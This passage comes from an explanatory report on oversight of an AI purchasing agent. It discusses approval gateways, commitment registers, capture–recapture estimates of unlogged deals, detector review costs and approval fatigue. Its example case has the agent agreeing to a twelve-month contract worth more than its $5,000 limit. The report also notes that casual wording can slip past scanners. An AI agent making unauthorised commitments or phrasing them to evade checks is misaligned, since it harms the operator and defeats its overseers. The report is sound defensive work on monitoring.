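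| How found | Weekly comparison of sent mail with the register |
| Status | Unauthorised; a manager must decide by 25 September |

The status field lets the company record a claim without admitting it is valid. It also gives somebody a deadline for objecting, and the supplier hasn't started work yet. The company could record an open promise to hold a price in the same register, with its expiry date and a rough estimate of what it might cost.

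With the gateway in place, the agent would have entered the contract's twelve-month term and $900 monthly price in the form, and the gateway would have held the draft because the $10,800 total exceeds the $5,000 limit. The approver could then have asked the supplier for a monthly contract. If the agent had skipped the form and written "we accept for twelve months" in an ordinary email, a scanner might have held the message, since those words are much easier to recognise than "happy to go ahead on those terms".

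If the scanner had also missed the contract, the weekly check might have found it. If not, the first invoice could have revealed it. Besides applying the $5,000 limit, the payment system should not automatically pay any invoice that doesn't match an entry in the register. This would have alerted the company to the contract after one month instead of three, and possibly before it had paid anything.

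None of these later checks cancels the contract. The company might still have to negotiate with the supplier or pay the full amount, but it would know how much was at stake while it could still reject the deal promptly.

### Estimating how many commitments are missing

An operator can use capture–recapture to estimate how many items its log has missed without finding them all. Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark some fish, return them to the lake, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

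Suppose an agent's log holds 180 commitments. The operator asks a sample of counterparties what the agent has agreed with them, and they report 100 commitments. Ninety of these are in the log. The log therefore seems to contain 90/100, or 90%, of all commitments, and the estimated total is

180 × 100 / 90 = 200

About 20 commitments are therefore missing from the log. The counterparties have already identified ten of them, so roughly ten more should exist outside the sample.

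The estimate is less precise than it looks. If the 100 reported commitments were a simple random sample, the result would be consistent with log coverage of about 83% to 94%, or roughly 10 to 38 missing commitments. The real range is probably wider, because one careless exchange with a supplier can produce several missing commitments at once.

The method also assumes independence: a commitment is equally likely to be in the log whether or not the counterparty reports it. This may well be false, because a formal order with a number is likely to be in both parties' records, while neither may have written down a casual promise in a chat. If there were 40 promises that neither party recorded, on top of the 200 commitments, the log would still contain 180, the counterparties would still report 100, and 90 would still match. The estimate would stay at 200, but the true total would be 240, with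 60 missing from the log.

The estimate can also be too high. If suppliers reply mainly when they suspect that the customer has forgotten something, unrecorded deals will be overrepresented in the sample.

An operator that writes only to the suppliers in its purchasing system will miss any that the agent found by itself. It should also draw the names of other counterparties from email addresses, card payments and the websites the agent visited.

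Poor matching can also distort the estimate. If five of the ten unmatched commitments were in the log under another company name, the correct number of matches would be 95. The estimated total would fall to about 189, and the number missing would drop from 20 to about nine. Somebody should therefore check every apparent mismatch by hand before reporting the estimate.

### The cost of scanning messages

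The earlier example of a detector that found 90% of the 50 commitments in 10,000 messages can also show how much work reviewers would have. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of the other messages instead of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a commitment | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Contains no commitment | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Reviewers would read 244 flagged messages to find 45 commitments, so more than four out of five alerts would be false. At three minutes each, the work would take about 12 hours. Reading all 10,000 messages at one minute each would take about 167 hours.

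The operator could make the detector more sensitive, but reviewers would have to read many more messages. If the detector then found 49 commitments and wrongly flagged 10% of the other messages, reviewers would have 1,044 messages to read, which would take about 52 hours. Finding the four additional commitments would take 40 more hours, or ten hours each. That may be worthwhile for an agent that negotiates large contracts, but probably not for one that buys office supplies.

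The detector's misses are also hard to measure. Only five of the 9,756 messages that it didn't flag contain a commitment, so a reviewer who read 500 of them at random would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding a commitment. Testing the detector with planted messages that contain known commitments takes less work, although it may detect commitments more easily in the testers' wording than in the agent's.

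The five missed commitments might still turn up in a supplier's statement or an unmatched invoice. The operator could therefore use a moderately sensitive detector and use the time saved to write to suppliers, whose records don't depend on how the agent phrased its email.

### Cost, delay, fatigue and surveillance

Broker-dealers' experience gives a rough idea of how much work record-keeping takes. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025), a summary of an official notice, reports an SEC estimate of 254 hours a year, or a little over six weeks of one person's time, for each of about 3,298 firms under Rule 17a-4. The average covers many kinds of business record and combines huge banks with tiny firms, so it can't be used to predict the work for a company with one purchasing agent. Such a company has far fewer channels to watch, but it has to build or buy the gateway.

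A small operator could start with the cheapest controls, which are sending suppliers a notice and stopping automatic payment of unmatched invoices. Neither requires new AI software. The gateway makes more sense once the agent can make commitments that would seriously hurt the company.

Holding drafts for approval can also make a company miss a good price. If a supplier's offer expires at five o'clock while the approver is on a plane, the company pays more the next day. But the detector in the example would hold only 244 of 10,000 messages, or about 2.4%. A manager can approve routine purchases in advance, such as monthly contracts with known suppliers, so that the gateway doesn't hold them. For other purchases, the agent can ask the supplier to keep the offer open. Some delay is unavoidable, and an operator that can't accept any should lower the amount its agent may commit.

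Approval fatigue is the more serious objection, because it weakens the control while leaving a record that looks fine. If the 10,000 messages cover a month, reviewers will get about a dozen alerts each working day, perhaps two of them real. After a few weeks, a busy reviewer may click "approve" on all of them. The operator can reduce this risk by sorting alerts by possible cost, so that a reviewer sees a twelve-month contract before an order for pens. It can also monitor approval times and follow up when a reviewer approves a long contract in four seconds, which is too little time to read it.

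Employees also have good reason to worry about surveillance. When JPMorgan ordered staff to search years of texts on their personal phones for work messages, some panicked, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Staff Irked Over Order to Save Texts on Personal Phones* (2021). A company that wanted to trace every use of an agent's words could make the same demand.

A company can avoid most privacy problems by monitoring the agent's accounts instead of employees' phones. The agent has no privacy to protect, but the people who write to it do. The company should therefore tell suppliers and staff that it stores these exchanges, limit who can read them, and delete exchanges that contain no commitment sooner than those that do. This monitoring would miss a promise that an employee makes by copying the agent's draft into a personal message. The company might still learn of that promise, without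 searching the employee's phone, by asking the supplier what agreements it has with the company.

### Results from firms that use these controls

No company appears to have published measurements showing that these controls reduced its agents' unrecorded commitments. The laboratory tests of gateways measured delays and blocked attacks, and the surveys covered access and identity.

The evidence from finance doesn't fill this gap. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the SEC's campaign improved firms' efforts to keep records. That is plausible after $2.3 billion in penalties, but greater effort doesn't show how many business messages still go through private phones. A drop in cases wouldn't show it either, since the SEC has lost interest in bringing them.

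A company could run a fairly cheap first test of a gateway by having employees pose as suppliers. They could make 50 deals with the agent by email, chat and web form, and count how many reached the register before and after the company installed the gateway. The testers would know the true number of commitments, which a company doesn't know in ordinary business, but the test would cover only the kinds of promise they had thought of.
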